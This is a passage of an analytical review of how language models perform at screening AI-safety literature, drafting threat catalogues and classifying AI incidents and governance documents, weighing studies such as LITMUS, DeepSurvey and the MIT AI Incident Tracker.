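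Full texts generally helped. Having the model read every paper in full, instead of screening abstracts first and then reading the papers that passed, raised final recall from 0.81 to 0.89 but lowered precision from 0.75 to 0.68. It also raised the screening time from about 4 to 10 hours and the cost of converting PDFs to text from $37 to $303. Both increases are still small next to the 385 hours of work that the team estimates for human reviewers, so reading every paper in full may be worthwhile for AI safety, where many papers are free to download.

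Recall was highest, at 0.92, when people screened the abstracts and the model read the full texts. But the human decisions came from the same reviews that supplied the correct answers, so the abstract screening could hardly miss a relevant study. In a new review, the people screening abstracts would make mistakes.

### A review with contested terms

Relevant papers are harder to find by keyword in AI safety than in epidemiology. A paper on how Ebola spreads will almost certainly contain the word "Ebola". In AI safety, "alignment" can mean keeping an AI system from pursuing goals that its developers never intended, or training a chatbot to follow instructions. In other parts of machine learning, it can mean matching images to captions. Different terms can also describe the same problem. One paper may use "reward hacking" and another "specification gaming" for a system that scores well without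 doing what its designers wanted, so a search for one term can miss papers that use the other.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) uses a closer analogue for its test. Its scoping review, which maps the research on a broad question, asked how people find meaning in one another's gaze. A paper may report eye-tracking data without discussing what a gaze means to anyone, or study social inference without describing its subject as the meaning of gaze. A screener therefore has to work out how each paper treats its subject, much as they would with "alignment" or "deception" in AI safety.

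The search found 5,291 records. The review's lead removed 4,160 of them by title, and nine workflows screened the remaining 1,131 with the same criteria. In one workflow the lead screened all of them alone, and in another four trained psychology students divided them up. The other seven were runs of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 or Gemini 3.1 through the ordinary web interfaces in March 2026. Some runs received about 100 records per file, some received all of them in one file, and one worked through them ten at a time. Any record that a workflow marked as "include" or "unclear" counted as kept.

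The team used four of the workflows to choose which papers to read in full: the lead, the students, the first GPT-5.4 run with files of 100, and the Gemini 3 run with files of 100. The team tried to obtain every paper that at least one of the four kept. The lead read the 859 papers the team could get and judged 316 eligible. The table gives the share of all records that each workflow kept, which determines how much reading remains, and its recall among the 316.

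| Workflow | Records kept | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Review lead | 42.2% | 82.9% |
| Four students | 45.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, files of about 100 | 43.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4, same procedure again | 45.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4, ten at a time | 44.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4, all at once | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1, files of about 100 | 56.7% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3, files of about 100 | 63.1% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3, all at once | 59.0% | 66.1% |

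GPT-5.4 did about as well as the people when it worked through files of 100, and it left nearly the same amount of reading. It needed about 12 to 24 minutes of a person's attention, compared with almost 20 hours for the lead. But every workflow, human or not, missed at least 16% of the eligible studies.

Both models lost a third of the records when all of them were uploaded at once, which is the easiest way to use a chatbot for this task. Figalová and colleagues point out that they did not vary the conditions one by one, so they can't be sure that file size was the cause. Reviewers still have good reason to split the records, because smaller files also make it easier to check that the model has covered every record.

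Keeping more records didn't reliably raise recall either. Gemini 3 kept the most but found fewer eligible studies than GPT-5.4 did with files of 100 records. A model that seems cautious because it keeps many records may just be poor at telling relevant papers from irrelevant ones.

The two GPT-5.4 runs with the same procedure had almost identical recall but did not find all the same studies. They disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 records, and 29 of the 316 eligible studies appeared in only one run. Two researchers who used the same prompt and model a day apart could therefore base their reviews on partly different evidence without being able to tell from the overall figures.

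The lead and the students agreed on 72.8% of records, while the two GPT-5.4 runs agreed on 91.7%. The lead and the students made different mistakes, so together they kept 310 of the 316 eligible studies (98.1%), compared with 276 (87.3%) for the two GPT-5.4 runs together. The lead and the first GPT-5.4 run together kept 307, with almost the same amount of reading as the two human workflows.

All these recall figures depend on which papers the team read. The team did not read the full papers for 209 of the 1,131 records, because all four original workflows had rejected them. The later GPT-5.4 run, which screened ten records at a time, kept 13 of the 209. The team rechecked those 13 abstracts and found that 11 were clearly out of scope and that the other two papers should have been read in full. Any eligible study among the 209 is missing from the published figures and would lower the recall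 of all four original workflows if it were counted.

The team also couldn't obtain 63 papers, and nobody checked the 4,160 records that the lead had removed by title. Only the lead judged eligibility, which may have favoured the lead's own screening.

### Differences between models and between reviews

Tests by Hida and colleagues suggest that it is unsafe to choose a model for one review because it did well in another. They gave 12 models the papers from two software engineering reviews, one on research that combines AI with human-computer interaction and the other on types of players in educational games. They measured accuracy as the share of decisions that matched those of the human reviewers.

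Accuracy ranged from 61% to 83% in the first review and from 37% to 84% in the second. Rejecting every paper would have given 61% and 68%, so the weakest models did no better than that. Llama 4 Scout was third best in the first review, at 80%. In the second, it scored 68% by rejecting nearly every paper, including almost all the relevant ones.

Many of the models also changed some of their answers when Hida and colleagues repeated the task five times, even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how accurate current ones are. The inconsistency persisted in GPT-5.4, whose two runs differed, though those runs used the default settings.

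Older methods remained competitive in this test. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, was 80% accurate in the second review after training on 50 labelled papers, while GPT-4.1 was 83% accurate without any labelled examples. Their uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the two may have been equally accurate.

### The best screening results

The strongest results come from combining several models and accepting many irrelevant papers. Zabaleta and Lin had groups of models vote on abstracts and kept those with enough votes. The most cautious setup found every relevant record in their test set, with a precision of 27.5%, and reduced the screening work for people by about 90%. Accepting a recall of 98% raised precision to 41.1%. Thode and colleagues also combined several models and, according to Hida and colleagues, reached a recall of 99% and a precision of 27% in software engineering.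 At a precision of about 27%, people would still have to read nearly three irrelevant abstracts for every relevant one.

Recall was perfect partly because Zabaleta and Lin picked the arrangement for having missed nothing in the test set. The set was also small, as the whole labelled sample it came from contained only 52 relevant records. They then used the arrangement on about 41,000 new records and checked 500 of the 36,816 that it rejected. Two of the 500 were relevant. Over all the rejected records, that 0.4% miss rate would mean about 147 missed papers, against the 1,819 that the review found, and would put recall at roughly 93%. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, so the true figure could be well above or below this. Even so, 93% would be very good for a tenth of the work.

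Reviewers can also train a model on records they have already labelled. Yamoah and colleagues trained a very small open-weight model for two minutes on 315 hand-labelled abstracts from their review of generative AI in computing education. It then screened 8,277 other records and found 31 of the 34 relevant ones. Its precision was only 2.69%, but because so few records were relevant, people would have had to check only 14% of the 8,277.

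With only 34 relevant records, a recall of 91% is a rough estimate. The trained model also made identical decisions in three runs at different temperatures. This is unsurprising if the model always chose its most likely next word, as the paper describes, because temperature would then have had no effect. Getting the same answer every time is still useful to a reviewer.

Studies in health research have also reported favourable results. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* cites work by Cao and colleagues and by Homiar and colleagues in which carefully developed prompts kept most relevant papers and rejected most irrelevant ones across several reviews. Figalová and colleagues cite a large evaluation by Sanghera and colleagues, which found that pairing models with each other or with people can raise recall, by an amount that varies between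 reviews.

These successes are consistent with the weaker results for gaze and for pathogens, because reviews of medical treatments usually have precise criteria, such as a type of patient and a type of trial, and a model can check an abstract against them almost line by line. None of these tests used AI safety papers. A review of a narrow technical question in AI safety, such as which experiments measured a particular behaviour, might come close to the medical results, but a review of everything written about "loss of control" probably would not.

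### Surveys that experts prefer

*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes beyond screening papers and writes the whole survey. It finds papers through Semantic Scholar, follows citations in both directions and filters out papers that seem off topic. It then reads the remaining papers in full, groups and compares them, examines their published code and writes the survey, checking its citations along the way.

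In blind comparisons, experts preferred DeepSurvey's surveys overall to human-written ones on the same topics in 20 of 24 cases (83.3%). They preferred DeepSurvey's in every comparison for depth of content and in half for writing quality. The experts were volunteer students and researchers. The sample is small, but a result this lopsided is unlikely to be luck.

Readers' comparisons of two surveys are a poor guide to coverage. Readers judge what is in the surveys, and one that discusses 60 papers in depth can easily seem better than one that mentions 200 in passing. They can mark a survey down for leaving out a paper only if they know the paper exists. An expert will notice if a famous paper is missing but may not notice a missing obscure preprint, and searches are most likely to miss obscure preprints.

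The automatic scores don't measure how many relevant papers the system missed either. Yang and colleagues report a "citation recall" of 0.630, but this is the share of claims that their citations support, not the share of relevant papers that the system found. A language model also gave the surveys 8.9 out of 10 for comprehensiveness, but it was judging how complete the text seems.

DeepSurvey deliberately favors depth over breadth. Yang and colleagues designed it mainly for AI research agents, and they argue that the models behind these agents already know the established work in a field, so a longer list of papers adds little. This is reasonable for an agent choosing a method for an experiment, but less so for someone drafting a threat catalogue. They may need the one paper that describes an unusual danger, and even a complete survey would leave out threats that no paper describes.

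A more direct test would check how many papers from an independent list appear in the survey. That list could come from a human-written survey, but people also cite papers for reasons other than relevance. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, a language model rated 51% of the citations in such lists as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of the papers selected by the best automated systems. The comparison favours the automated systems, because they select papers for similarity to the topic and the judge was scoring much the same thing. But if even part of the difference is real, a system could miss many of the papers on a human list without missing anything important.

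## Listed threats that do not apply

A model that drafts a threat catalogue can also list threats that do not apply, an error some tool builders call hallucination. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a tool that reads a system's code and drafts possible attacks on it, and acknowledges that the tool's models can invent threats or attack steps that do not apply to that system.

Hallucination usually means stating something false as fact, such as citing a paper that does not exist. A threat is harder to call false because it concerns something that might happen. Entries can also be faulty for different reasons, which call for different checks. Suppose a shop's chatbot answers customers' questions about their orders. It can read the order records but can't change them, issue refunds or send messages.

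| Kind of entry | Example for the chatbot | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreports its source | "Attackers have stolen records through chatbots like this", citing an incident in which a chatbot gave a wrong delivery date | Read the source |
| Inapplicable | An attacker talks the chatbot into refunding an order | Look up what the system can do |
| Duplicate | "Reveals one customer's address to another" and "discloses delivery details to the wrong person" | Compare the entries |
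| Speculative but reasonable | Thieves hold thousands of automated conversations to learn which homes expect expensive deliveries | Ask whether each step is possible |

*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) gives examples of models misreporting their sources in tests on cybersecurity reports. One model presented a commit ID, which labels a saved version of some code, as the fingerprint of a malicious file. The two are easy to confuse because both are long strings of letters and digits. Another answer gave the right code for an attack technique but the name of a different technique. The attacks may have been real in both cases, but a security team that scanned its computers for the false fingerprint would find nothing and might conclude that it was safe.

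A threat is inapplicable if the harm could not plausibly arise, which depends on the system and its setting. The refund attack would apply if the shop connected its chatbot to the payment system. A catalogue for AI in general will contain few inapplicable threats, because some system will usually meet the conditions for each one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. Their estimated probability of a catastrophic outcome stayed above 5% for all 24, even assuming that companies and governments adopted cost-effective mitigations. These estimates don't show that all 24 risks apply to any particular system, such as a spell-checker.

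Speculative threats are easy to mistake for inapplicable ones because neither kind has caused any incidents. For example, a shop's chatbot might have access to customers' addresses but no connection to the payment system. Thieves could hold thousands of conversations with it to collect addresses, so that threat applies even though it is speculative. The threat of a customer persuading it to refund an order doesn't apply, because the chatbot can't issue refunds, whatever the customer types.

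### A claim about possible harm

In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at IBM Research to find evidence for and against listed risks. They point out that no record can prove or disprove a claim of the form "X is a risk in Y". Two equally informed experts can disagree about such a claim, because the judgement depends on which harms they choose to consider as well as on the evidence. An incident shows that the harm can happen in at least one system, but a lack of incidents doesn't show that it can't.

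Whether a listed threat applies is still partly a factual question. If two experts disagree because one thinks a shop's chatbot can issue refunds, someone can check. But more evidence won't help if they disagree about whether a one-in-a-million leak belongs on the list.

The clearest hallucinated threats are entries that depend on something the system doesn't have. Software can catch many of these. *ThreatForest* ties its models to evidence from the code and rejects outputs that name nonexistent components. An expert then flags false positives, which is necessary because a threat can name a real component but depend on conditions that never arise.

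The way people set the task can also lead a model to list threats that don't apply. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool for STPA, a hazard analysis method that looks at how a system's commands could cause harm. Ordinary code creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command, and a language model fills the slots. This prevents the model from skipping a combination, but the model may describe a hazard where there is none because it has a slot to fill. Asking a chatbot for twenty threats probably has a similar effect.

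The same tool gives the model common hazards from fields such as aviation and medicine to reduce hallucination. This should make the entries more realistic, but a hazard that is common in aviation may not apply to the system being analysed.

### How LITMUS checks a threat

LITMUS takes a description of one use of AI and one of the 24 subdomains in the MIT taxonomy, and looks for evidence that the risk applies. It adapts FactReasoner, an earlier program for checking factual statements. Tirupathi and colleagues wanted to know whether a method designed for facts would also work for possible harms. One of their examples is a speech-command system in a car:

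1. LITMUS joins the risk and the description into a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in a car's speech-command system".
2. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, splits the claim into smaller ones about parts of the system, such as its understanding of natural language. It also replaces pronouns and vague names, so that each smaller claim makes sense alone.
3. LITMUS searches Google for pages related to these claims.
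4. It estimates how strongly each page supports or contradicts a claim, and combines the estimates into a probability that the claim is true. The claim then counts as supported, contradicted or, if the probability is close to 50%, undecided.
5. If more than half of the smaller claims have support, the overall verdict is "supporting". Otherwise it is "contradicting". The verdict and the evidence go onto a risk card for that use.

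Checking one risk against one use takes two to three minutes on a laptop, so checking one system against all 24 subdomains takes about an hour.

For the speech-command system, LITMUS found 14 sources and rated discrimination as almost certainly a risk. Judging by their titles and excerpts, only one of the 14 was about bias in speech recognition, and five were about self-driving vehicles. Another came from a personal website that lists the risk under "Discrimination and toxicity", the name of a domain in the MIT taxonomy, so it may repeat the taxonomy rather than provide independent evidence. LITMUS gave all 14 sources the same probability, 90%. The rating is reasonable, because speech recognition can work worse for some speakers, but the one article about that is better evidence than the other 13 sources together.

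Another of the paper's sample risk cards seems to contain an inapplicable threat. The card describes a system that analyses data from a fleet of vehicles to improve operations and driver safety. LITMUS listed exposure to toxic content as a relevant risk, with a probability of 0.98, because AI training data from public websites is likely to contain toxic material. LITMUS had found a real source for this risk, and the concern would be reasonable for a chatbot trained on web text, but the system's description mentions neither a chatbot nor data from the web.

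### Results on 320 cases

To test LITMUS, Tirupathi and colleagues needed cases with known right answers. They took 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database and had a language model rewrite each as a short description of the system before anything went wrong, without company names or numbers. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew within a day because of its racist posts, was described as a chatbot that learns from conversations and aims to give helpful answers. Because the harm had happened, the right answer was that the risk applied.

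No database records the risks that a system doesn't have, so the team had ChatGPT write 120 cases, five for each subdomain, in which the risk supposedly did not apply. One case pairs environmental harm with an offline spell-checker that uses a fixed dictionary.

The team then gave every case to LITMUS and to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b twice, once with a claim that the risk applied and once with a claim that it didn't.

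| System and wording | Real risks found (of 200) | Real risks missed | Risks wrongly affirmed (of 120) | Correct answers (of 320) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, "is a risk" | 199 | 1 | 32 | 287 |
| LITMUS, "is a risk" | 196 | 4 | 33 | 283 |
| gpt-oss-120b, "is not a risk" | 200 | 0 | 55 | 265 |
| LITMUS, "is not a risk" | 177 | 23 | 11 | 286 |

When the claim asserted the risk, gpt-oss-120b and LITMUS both wrongly affirmed it in more than a quarter of the no-risk cases. When the claim denied the risk, gpt-oss-120b wrongly affirmed the risk in almost half of the no-risk cases. Tirupathi and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards finding a risk in any use. LITMUS wrongly affirmed the risk in only 11 no-risk cases, but it missed 23 real risks instead of 4.

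The counts show that at least 41 of LITMUS's answers changed with the wording, compared with at least 24 for gpt-oss-120b. The team nevertheless concludes that LITMUS, unlike gpt-oss-120b, is not sensitive to the wording. LITMUS's F1 score was 0.91 both times because it made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. With either wording it leaned towards agreeing with the claim, perhaps because searching for a claim tends to return pages that sound like it.

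LITMUS was also no more accurate than the plain model at its best. The paper reports an accuracy of 0.94 for LITMUS on claims that denied the risk, but the counts give 0.89. The plain model did just as well without any search when the claim asserted the risk. The comparison may be a little unfair to the method, because LITMUS runs on Llama 3.3, an older and smaller model that the team did not test alone. Current models are well ahead of both and may make fewer of these errors.

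LITMUS reached a precision of 0.86 with the asserting claims, but its precision would probably be lower in practice, because 200 of the 320 test cases involved a real risk. If someone checked a system against all 24 subdomains and only 6 applied, then at the rates in the table LITMUS would list about 6 risks that apply and 5 that don't, so nearly half of the list would be wrong.

LITMUS has a clearer advantage in its sources. The team checked 75 references that gpt-oss-120b gave for 15 uses of AI, and only a third had the title of a real paper. 18.7% had the right authors, year, venue and link. LITMUS takes its references from search results, so the pages exist, but as the fleet example shows, they may not be relevant to the system.

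Three experts also reviewed 50 of LITMUS's outputs. For each, they judged whether the smaller claim was consistent with the description, whether the retrieved text was relevant to it, and whether LITMUS had correctly labelled the text as supporting or contradicting it. Pairs of experts agreed 87% of the time on consistency, 67% on relevance and 62% on the label. Corrected for chance, their agreement on the label was 0.52, where 1 would be perfect.

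A majority of the experts agreed with LITMUS in 129 of the 146 judgements that had a majority (88.4%), and the team describes LITMUS's performance as comparable to that of expert reviewers. This probably overstates the result, because the experts could see LITMUS's label while they judged it, which may have made them more likely to agree. The questions also didn't ask whether the harm could plausibly arise in the system, so the 88.4% is weak evidence of how often LITMUS lists threats that do not apply.

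### The Zillow error

LITMUS missed real risks, including one at Zillow, an American property company that used an algorithm to help it buy houses for resale. Zillow closed its house-buying business in November 2021. *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) reports that chief executive Rich Barton said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected. Zillow still had 9,800 houses to sell and expected to lose money on them. According to *Incident 149* in the AI Incident Database, the pricing tool allegedly could not forecast prices three to six months ahead in a fast-changing market. The database files the incident under "lack of capability or robustness".

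LITMUS received a description of a model meant to forecast house prices accurately and reliably. It searched for evidence that such a model might lack capability and found research reporting that machine learning predicts house prices very accurately. It counted this research as evidence against the risk.

The research and Zillow's losses are compatible, since a model can do well on past sales and still fail when the market changes. Errors were so costly for Zillow because it was spending its own money based on the forecasts. The rewritten description left this out and said only that the model would help users make informed decisions. Researchers who present a new model also tend to report that it works, so a search for a technology's failures can return mostly successes.

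Evidence against a threat can be just as weak. For a program that grades exams, LITMUS found one source suggesting that lack of robustness is a risk and one suggesting that it isn't, but neither shows whether a program can mark exams reliably. The source against the risk was a paper that called its own AI model for monitoring students robust. The source for it noted that an overly simple grading system gives poor information about students' work, which seems to be about grading scales rather than software.

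### When the search finds nothing

In the Zillow case, LITMUS found evidence and misinterpreted it. It can also reject a risk without finding any relevant evidence, because its final verdict merges "contradicted" with "undecided". A verdict of "contradicting" may therefore mean that LITMUS found evidence against the risk, such as proof that the chatbot has no access to payments, or only that its search turned up nothing useful. Somebody who reads just the verdict on a risk card can't tell which.

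A search that finds no support for a risk is stronger evidence against it when people have studied the subject thoroughly. Suppose a risk has a 50% chance of applying to a system, and the search never finds support for a risk that doesn't apply. If the literature is extensive enough that the search would find support for a risk that applies 95% of the time, an empty result lowers the probability to about 5%. If the search would find support only 20% of the time, an empty result lowers it only to about 44%. LITMUS would return the same verdict in both cases.

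Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that LITMUS will tend to reject new hazards that have not yet happened or that nobody has documented, because few or no sources support them. Their example is multi-agent risks, which are harms that arise when several AI systems interact. Much less literature exists on these than on discrimination, so LITMUS rejected them more often, even where they applied. The researchers note that a risk absent from the literature may be the most important one to flag, and they recommend using LITMUS alongside experts who try to anticipate new hazards.

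Companies pay little attention to multi-agent risks too. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examined how the world's largest companies are responding to AI risks and found that at most 2% of the top 100 were responding to multi-agent risks, compared with 49% for discrimination. Yet the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave specialized AI developers primary responsibility for dealing with multi-agent risks, so they presumably thought the danger was real. A search of company documents would find almost nothing on the subject, and under LITMUS's rule that would be a reason to leave it off the list.

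A short description can also make a system look safer than a detailed one would, because LITMUS finds fewer supporting sources when the description is brief. This gives a developer who wants a short list of risks a reason to leave out detail.

Tirupathi and colleagues advise readers to treat undecided cases as gaps in the evidence. This would be easy to build into the verdict, since FactReasoner already keeps undecided claims separate. The risk card could then show "no evidence found" as a separate result, and a person could decide whether the threat is speculative but reasonable or could not happen.

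### Who wrote the answers

The test depends on doubtful answers, because ChatGPT wrote all 120 no-risk cases. In one of them, a program decides who is eligible for credit by applying fixed arithmetic to records of money flows, and the answer marked correct is that unfair discrimination is not a risk. But a rule based only on money can put some groups at a disadvantage. For example, people who have taken years off work to raise children, most of whom are women, will have smaller flows of income. A model that listed discrimination as a risk here would lose a mark for a reasonable answer. If there are many such cases, the systems made fewer real errors than the table suggests.

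In other ways the test may be too easy. The published descriptions of no-risk cases include the reason the risk is absent, such as a fixed dictionary or explicit safety thresholds. Real project descriptions seldom include such hints. The descriptions based on incidents read more like product brochures, in which systems "aim to" help and "seek to" improve things. A program could probably distinguish many of the no-risk descriptions from the incident-based ones by style alone, without understanding the risks. So it is hard to know whether the error rates would be higher or lower on real systems.

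The answers for the 200 incidents may also have come from a model. A program assigned the MIT categories in the AI Incident Database, which marks the Zillow incident's category as "Machine-Classified". The MIT AI Risk Repository also uses language models to classify that database's incidents for its charts. Tirupathi and colleagues do not state where their labels came from. If the labels came from the database, software produced the answers to both halves of the test.

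Human labels would be better but would still leave some doubt. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, wrote that the incident database does not offer one canonical truth, because reasonable people classify the same incident differently. The incidents at least show that something went wrong in a real system. The no-risk cases have no similar evidence behind them, so LITMUS's rate of wrongly affirmed risks is its least certain result.

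### The cost of a long list

Inapplicable entries take time to review. *CyberThreat-Eval* reports that cybersecurity analysts still have to put substantial effort into expanding and validating what models write. At two minutes each, the 1,725 risks in the MIT Repository would take a team more than 57 hours. A team with less time could easily discuss refund attacks on a chatbot that has no access to payments and never get to the leak of addresses.

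A long list can also be falsely reassuring. A manager who sees 60 entries may assume that the team has thought of everything, even if 40 of them don't apply and the other 20 describe the same few dangers in different words. Duplicates in a risk register can also lead two people to each assume that the other is handling the danger. It is unclear how much harm these problems do in practice, because the LITMUS experiment counted wrong entries but didn't measure their effects.

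For a first draft, a longer list is clearly better, even if some of its entries do not apply. Somebody who knows the chatbot can delete the refund attack in seconds, but a threat that nobody listed may never come up. In the LITMUS test, changing the wording from "is a risk" to "is not a risk" removed 22 wrong entries but lost 19 real risks.

The argument assumes that somebody will do the pruning and knows the system well enough to do it properly. Some entries will also take more than a few seconds to judge. The experts in the LITMUS study often disagreed about whether a text supported a risk, and a team that argues over every such entry will spend a lot of time pruning.

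A reviewer who deletes every threat without a documented incident is applying LITMUS's rule by hand, and will lose the speculative but reasonable threats along with the impossible ones. Finding no incidents is only a reason to keep looking. It helps to write down a reason for each deletion. A colleague can check a reason such as "The chatbot has no access to payments", and if the shop later adds refunds, the note shows which threat to put back.

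## Sorting threats and incidents into categories

After collecting entries for a catalogue, reviewers usually sort them into a taxonomy. A language model can sort entries into categories that people have defined, or propose the categories itself. A badly drawn category affects every entry in it, whereas a sorting mistake misplaces only one.

Most studies of sorting measure how often a model and a person choose the same category, but both can choose the wrong one. Suppose a scammer clones a man's voice and calls his mother to ask for bail money. This incident belongs in the MIT risk taxonomy's subdomain for fraud and scams, but a model and a reviewer might both choose the one for false information because the call was a lie. Disagreement doesn't prove a mistake either, since some incidents fit two categories equally well.

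### Threats that fit no category

A model that has to choose a category will put a new kind of threat into the closest existing one. Suppose a taxonomy has no category for harms caused by several AI systems interacting, and two pharmacies' pricing agents push each other's prices up until customers can't afford a medicine. A model might file this under "lack of robustness" because the software caused harm. If it files a hundred similar incidents the same way, a chart of incidents by category will show a growing robustness problem. Engineers may respond by testing each agent separately, and each will pass because the harm comes from the agents' interaction.

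One remedy is to let the model answer that no category fits. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three models each sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 types of weakness in language-model software, or marked them "out of scope". The research team counted "out of scope" as a correct answer for a real harm of another kind, such as a biased hiring tool. The team also treated incidents as ambiguous when the models disagreed, which is an easy way to choose which ones people should read.

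Somebody still has to review the items that didn't fit any category, because a weakness that nobody has described before could be among them, alongside items such as biased hiring tools. The MIT risk taxonomy team found a gap in its starting classification by tracking the risks that didn't fit.

### Ten incidents in the AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version, which called Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. The first call summarized the incident and assigned the risk categories. The second rated the severity of the harm using only the structured information about harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. Spot-checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a person's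 by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, so Mylius advised readers to treat the trends as illustrative.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a later, more formal test. The team chose ten incidents, one from each of the seven MIT domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the raw reports and classified them using the same instructions as the models. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a consensus label for each rating. The team compared eight models with this consensus, using the reviewers' agreement before the discussion as the human baseline.

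| Taxonomy | What it records | Ratings | Models' results with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | Seriousness of ten types of harm | 100 | Several reached or beat the human baseline |
| EU AI Act risk level | Regulatory tier, from minimal to unacceptable | 10 | Four of the eight did worse than chance |
| Causal | Cause, intent and timing | 30 | All eight beat the human baseline |
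| Domain | One of 7 broad types of risk | 10 | Most were close to the human baseline |
| Subdomain | One of 24 narrower types | 10 | Those below the baseline fell short by about one incident |

For severity and EU AI Act levels, the team measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The two reviewers' agreement was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU levels. The models had the most difficulty with the EU levels, where GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 27B all had negative scores. The errors had no strong direction: across all models and prompts, 43% were too high and 57% too low. The team thinks the models had trouble distinguishing the definitions of the levels.

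To fix this, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on every taxonomy. It was also the most consistent, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5. Consistent answers are useful for tracking trends, but they can still be wrong. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a model to classify each incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This removes random slips but keeps any mistake the model makes every time.

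The MIT AI Risk Initiative tells users of the tracker that the model's agreement with the expert consensus is comparable to the agreement between two experts. This comparison favours the model. If two reviewers each classify eight of ten incidents correctly at first, but make their mistakes on different incidents, they agree on only six. If their discussion then corrects every mistake, a model that matches the consensus on six incidents equals the reviewers' level of agreement but makes four mistakes, twice as many as either reviewer made. Comparing each reviewer's original answers with the consensus would be fairer in this respect, though it would favour the reviewers because they wrote the consensus.

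Ten incidents are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. If a model classifies seven of ten correctly, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The ten consensus labels cover at most ten of the 24 subdomains, so the test can't show whether the models recognise incidents in the other fourteen or more. Because the team picked incidents to represent each domain, the sample can't show how often an incident fits none of them. Opus 4.6 wrote the clarifications after the team had seen the errors on these same incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

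The team acknowledges most of this, treats differences of one or two incidents as noise, and plans a larger study with human-reviewed incidents held back for testing. A sample of ten was still useful for finding a large problem, because four models are unlikely to have done worse than chance on the EU levels through bad luck alone.

That problem matters for published figures. An earlier dashboard, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, reported that 3% of incidents would count as unacceptable under the EU AI Act and 35% as high risk. Sonnet 4, the tracker's model at the time of the pilot, was not among the four models that did worse than chance, but these percentages come from the taxonomy on which models did worst.

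### Six documents before 950

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger classification project. Researchers from MIT and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wanted to know which risks appear in AI laws, standards and similar documents. According to CSET, they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950. By April 2026 the total had passed 1,000.

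Six documents are enough to reject a model that gets the task wrong, but they are weak evidence that a model is reliable. A model that made no mistakes on all six could still make mistakes in as many as 39% of similar documents (at 95% confidence). Each document is rated on many categories, so the team had more than six data points, but these ratings are related. A model that gets the purpose of a law wrong will probably get several ratings wrong as a result. Six documents are also too few to reliably show which of two good models is better.

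CSET listed "governance failure", the danger that rules and oversight do not work, first among the most covered risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* withdraws that conclusion in a note because the model's understanding of the category is "not correct enough". A law that creates an oversight board uses many words about governance, but it may never mention the danger that governance will fail.

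On another page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model overestimates coverage wherever governance-related language is present, yet lists governance failure among the most covered risks. Someone who copied the list without the warning could conclude that lawmakers are very worried about failing oversight. Classifying more documents would not correct this bias, which consistently inflates the count. The Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way and calls the patterns indicative until it is finished.

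### When a model agrees with people more than they agree with each other

*Unmitigated?*, the October 2026 study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, reports a much larger validation. GPT-5.2 classified 7,085 passages from company documents in two stages, first deciding whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk and then which of the 24 MIT subdomains applied. Human coders independently classified a random sample of 500 passages.

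On the first question, kappa between the model and a person ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, depending on the person. Between two people, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.72. For the specific risks, the team used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that both raters chose by the number that at least one of them chose. It ranged from 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a person, and from 0.48 to 0.64 between two people.

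A model can agree with each human coder more than the coders agree with each other if the coders make different mistakes and the model's answers fall between theirs. For example, one coder may read "risk" strictly and another loosely. The result is good evidence that replacing a human coder with GPT-5.2 would not have made the coding less consistent.

Agreement between the model and the coders doesn't establish that the labels are correct. If a company writes that it values human oversight of AI, the model and all the coders might count this as acknowledging a risk, even though the company has named none. They would then agree perfectly, and the study would overstate how many companies acknowledge risks. The higher kappas also apply only to whether a risk is present. The model's advantage was less clear in identifying which risk was present, and the study's main findings depend on that.

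For those findings, a person made the final decision on each company and each risk after looking at the model's labels, the supporting quotations and the original documents. This procedure is probably better at catching wrong labels than omitted ones, since the reviewer has little reason to look at a passage that the model left unlabelled.

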